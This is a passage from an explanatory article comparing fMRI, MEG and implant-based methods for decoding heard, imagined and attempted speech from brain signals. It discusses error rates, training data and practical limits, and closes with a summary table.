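The test was also much easier than decoding a story. The decoder knew when each word began and how many words the sentence had. Nobody had heard the sentences, because the researchers assembled them from MEG recordings of separate words. The researchers also told the language model that the text was a patient's message, and with a more general instruction the error rate was 55.2%. The 36.6% error rate therefore doesn't show that MEG is better than fMRI at decoding natural speech.

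The recordings came from *LibriBrain100* (2026), for which Mantegna, Jayalath and colleagues recorded one person for about 80 hours, five times as long as each Texas volunteer. They call that much recording impractical for ordinary users, so they also recorded 32 other people for about 40 minutes each. Fine-tuning a model on the shorter recordings made up for a good part of the missing data. The dataset includes six hours of stories from *The Moth*, which should eventually allow a more direct comparison with the Texas method. In the current benchmark, models choose among 50 words whose starting times are known, and *Technical Report MEG2text* (2026) found that a leading model never ranked some of those words in its top ten.

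MEG has done worse at decoding meaning. In *The Semantic Bottleneck* (2026), Landau, Jayalath and Parker Jones trained a decoder on 62 hours of recordings from one person listening to Sherlock Holmes. The decoder predicts one list of numbers that represents the meaning of a whole sentence, and a second model turns the list into text. This method doesn't require the start time of each word.

The output was only slightly better than what the system produced from noise. BLEU-1 was 0.100 with the brain data and 0.086 without it, and BERTScore was 0.830 with the data and 0.819 without it. The word error rate was 193%, or nearly two corrections for every word in the original. The Texas decoder had a quarter as much data from each person, and in Shalev's rerun its text ranked with about the top 1% of texts written without a scan. The tests differ, and a story gives a decoder more context than a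 single sentence, but the contrast suggests fMRI has a real advantage for decoding meaning.

### Imagined speech

Decoding silent speech is more useful to a patient than decoding heard speech, but MEG decoders can do very little with silent speech so far. In *Neural Decoding of Spontaneous Overt and Intended Speech* (2024), Dash, Ferrari and Wang recorded seven healthy adults who said, or intended to say, "yes" or "no" whenever they liked. A neural network identified the spoken word 90% of the time and the intended word 67% of the time, with chance at 50%.

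One obstacle to decoding imagined speech is that researchers don't know when a person imagines each word. In *Zero-Shot Imagined Speech Decoding via Imagined-to-Listened MEG Mapping*, Maghsoudi and Shamma (2026) dealt with this by recruiting 17 musicians, who are good at keeping time in their heads. The musicians memorised two Bach melodies and two excerpts from the poem *A Visit from St. Nicholas*. They listened to each piece ten times and imagined it ten times, with a silent clock on a screen to mark the beat.

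The researchers trained a model to convert a recording of a person imagining into the recording that listening would have produced, much as Tang and Huth's converter turns one person's scan into another's. They then decoded the result with a model trained only on listening. For people whose recordings they had left out of training, the correct word ranked higher among 76 candidates than chance would predict.

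The effect was small. In a simpler test, the converted recordings identified which of the four pieces a person was imagining 34% of the time, compared with 25% by chance and 72% for real listening. Everyone also imagined the same pieces at the same tempo, so the decoder may partly have learned where in the poem a person was. It would need to work on a new text before anyone could say it decodes imagined words in general.

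The Texas test of imagined stories was small too, but that decoder generated its own text, about stories it hadn't been trained on. On the present evidence, fMRI is ahead of MEG for imagined speech, although neither is close to a usable device.

### Captions for watched and remembered videos

In November 2025, *Mind captioning* extended fMRI decoding from stories to videos. Tomoyasu Horikawa, a researcher in Japan, scanned volunteers while they watched short silent clips. Horikawa used a language model to turn written captions of the clips into lists of numbers, then trained linear models to predict those numbers from the scans.

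This method is closer to the direct method of Pereira and colleagues than to the Texas decoder. To turn the predicted numbers into a sentence, the system starts with meaningless text, replaces some words with suggestions from a second language model, and keeps the versions whose numbers are closest to the prediction. After many rounds, the text becomes a description of the clip. Unlike the Texas decoder, the system can go back and change any word. The method suits a short clip, which needs only one sentence, but would be harder to use on a ten-minute story.

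The system also described clips that the volunteers were recalling from an earlier viewing, though these descriptions were less accurate. It could still produce structured descriptions without data from the brain's main language areas. This strengthens Huth's interpretation of the Texas film test, that such decoders pick up something other than language. Silent narration is still possible, since it could also affect other parts of the brain, but it is less likely to explain the whole result.

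Horikawa's decoder would suit someone who wants to convey a scene. A patient who wants to say "please call my sister tomorrow" has no scene to picture, so the Texas decoder, which was trained on stories, is closer to what they need.

### Speaking through an implant

Patients already use speech implants in everyday life. Cassella (2026) reports in *Brain Implant Lets Man With Severe Paralysis Speak in His Own Voice* that Casey Harrell, the man with ALS in the University of California, Davis, study, can move almost no part of his body. Constantin reports that Harrell works full time and uses the system without researchers present. D'Ascoli and colleagues wrote in 2025 that implants can be hard to maintain beyond several months, but Harrell's has worked for two years.

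Text also leaves out the tone and timing of speech. The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026) describes a newer UC Davis system that turns brain signals directly into a voice, with a delay of 10 milliseconds. A reanalysis of one 46-year-old man's data raised the share of intelligible words to 94%. A 58-year-old woman who had trained as a singer before losing her voice to ALS sang a scale. Outside experts said the improved version still needed testing in real time.

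A Shanghai team that includes the implant company StairMed announced results for Mandarin on 26 November 2026 but has not published a paper. According to Inside BCI's *Shanghai team uses a second, tone-reading brain implant to decode Mandarin speech* (2026), a woman with ALS received two wireless implants in September, one of them to detect the tones that distinguish many Mandarin words. After she had trained for over a month, the system could turn her attempted speech into text at about 80 characters a minute with more than 95% accuracy. Decoding was faster but less accurate when she spoke silently, at about 110 characters a minute with over 90% accuracy. These figures come from one patient and from people with an interest in the product, so they are weaker evidence than the UC Davis study.

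Most of these systems rely on attempts to speak, which can be tiring for someone with severe paralysis. In 2025, a Stanford-led team showed that implants in the motor cortex could also decode inner speech, which produces a similar but weaker signal there. The decoder could sometimes pick up words that a participant hadn't meant to communicate, so recording from an area that controls movement doesn't guarantee that thoughts stay private. As a safeguard, the team tested a system that started decoding only after the person imagined a password.

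### What fMRI still offers

The table groups the main results by the task the person was doing. Error rates are comparable only within a task, and even those comparisons are imperfect because the tests differ.

| Task | Method | Tested on | Training per person | Result | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing a story | fMRI, Texas decoder | 3 healthy people | 16 hours | 92–94% word error | Text after the scan, in a scanner room |
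| Hearing separate words | MEG | 1 healthy person | About 80 hours | 37% word error with five recordings of each word | Text after the recording, in a shielded room |
| Typing | MEG, Brain2Qwerty v2 | 9 healthy people | 10 hours | 39% word error | Text after the typing, in a scanner room |
| Attempted typing | Implant | 2 people with paralysis | As few as 30 sentences | 1.6% word error | Up to 22 words a minute |
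| Attempted speech | Implant, UC Davis | 1 man with ALS | – | 99% accuracy | Daily use at home |
| Attempted speech in Mandarin | Implant, Shanghai (announcement) | 1 woman with ALS | Over a month | Over 95% accuracy | About 80 characters a minute |

The Texas decoder has the highest error rate in the table, partly because it had the hardest task. It had to produce ten minutes of continuous text from scans of a listener who wasn't moving, without being given the timing of the words. Word error rate also counts paraphrased words as errors.

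fMRI images the whole brain at once, in voxels a few millimetres wide. A speech implant records from small patches of cortex that surgeons have to choose in advance. MEG covers the whole head but blurs neighbouring areas together, which matters little for decoding keystrokes but probably matters more for decoding ideas. Because meaning is spread over much of the cortex, fMRI can detect it without relying on any movement. That makes fMRI more useful for research on how the brain represents ideas, and it is why the Texas team hopes to help people with aphasia.

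The scans might also help improve implants. If a patient's map of meaning showed a small area with an unusually strong signal, surgeons could consider placing electrodes there, and the patient would no longer need the scanner. Nobody has yet shown that this works for continuous language.

fMRI's error rate rules it out for daily use, and so does the need to lie still inside a large machine whenever a person wants to say something. The decoder also has to wait for the blood signal, a delay that faster computers wouldn't remove. MEG could be used outside the scanner room if portable sensors work well enough, but an fMRI decoder would have to switch to a different technique, such as a cap of light sensors, which would have the same delay.
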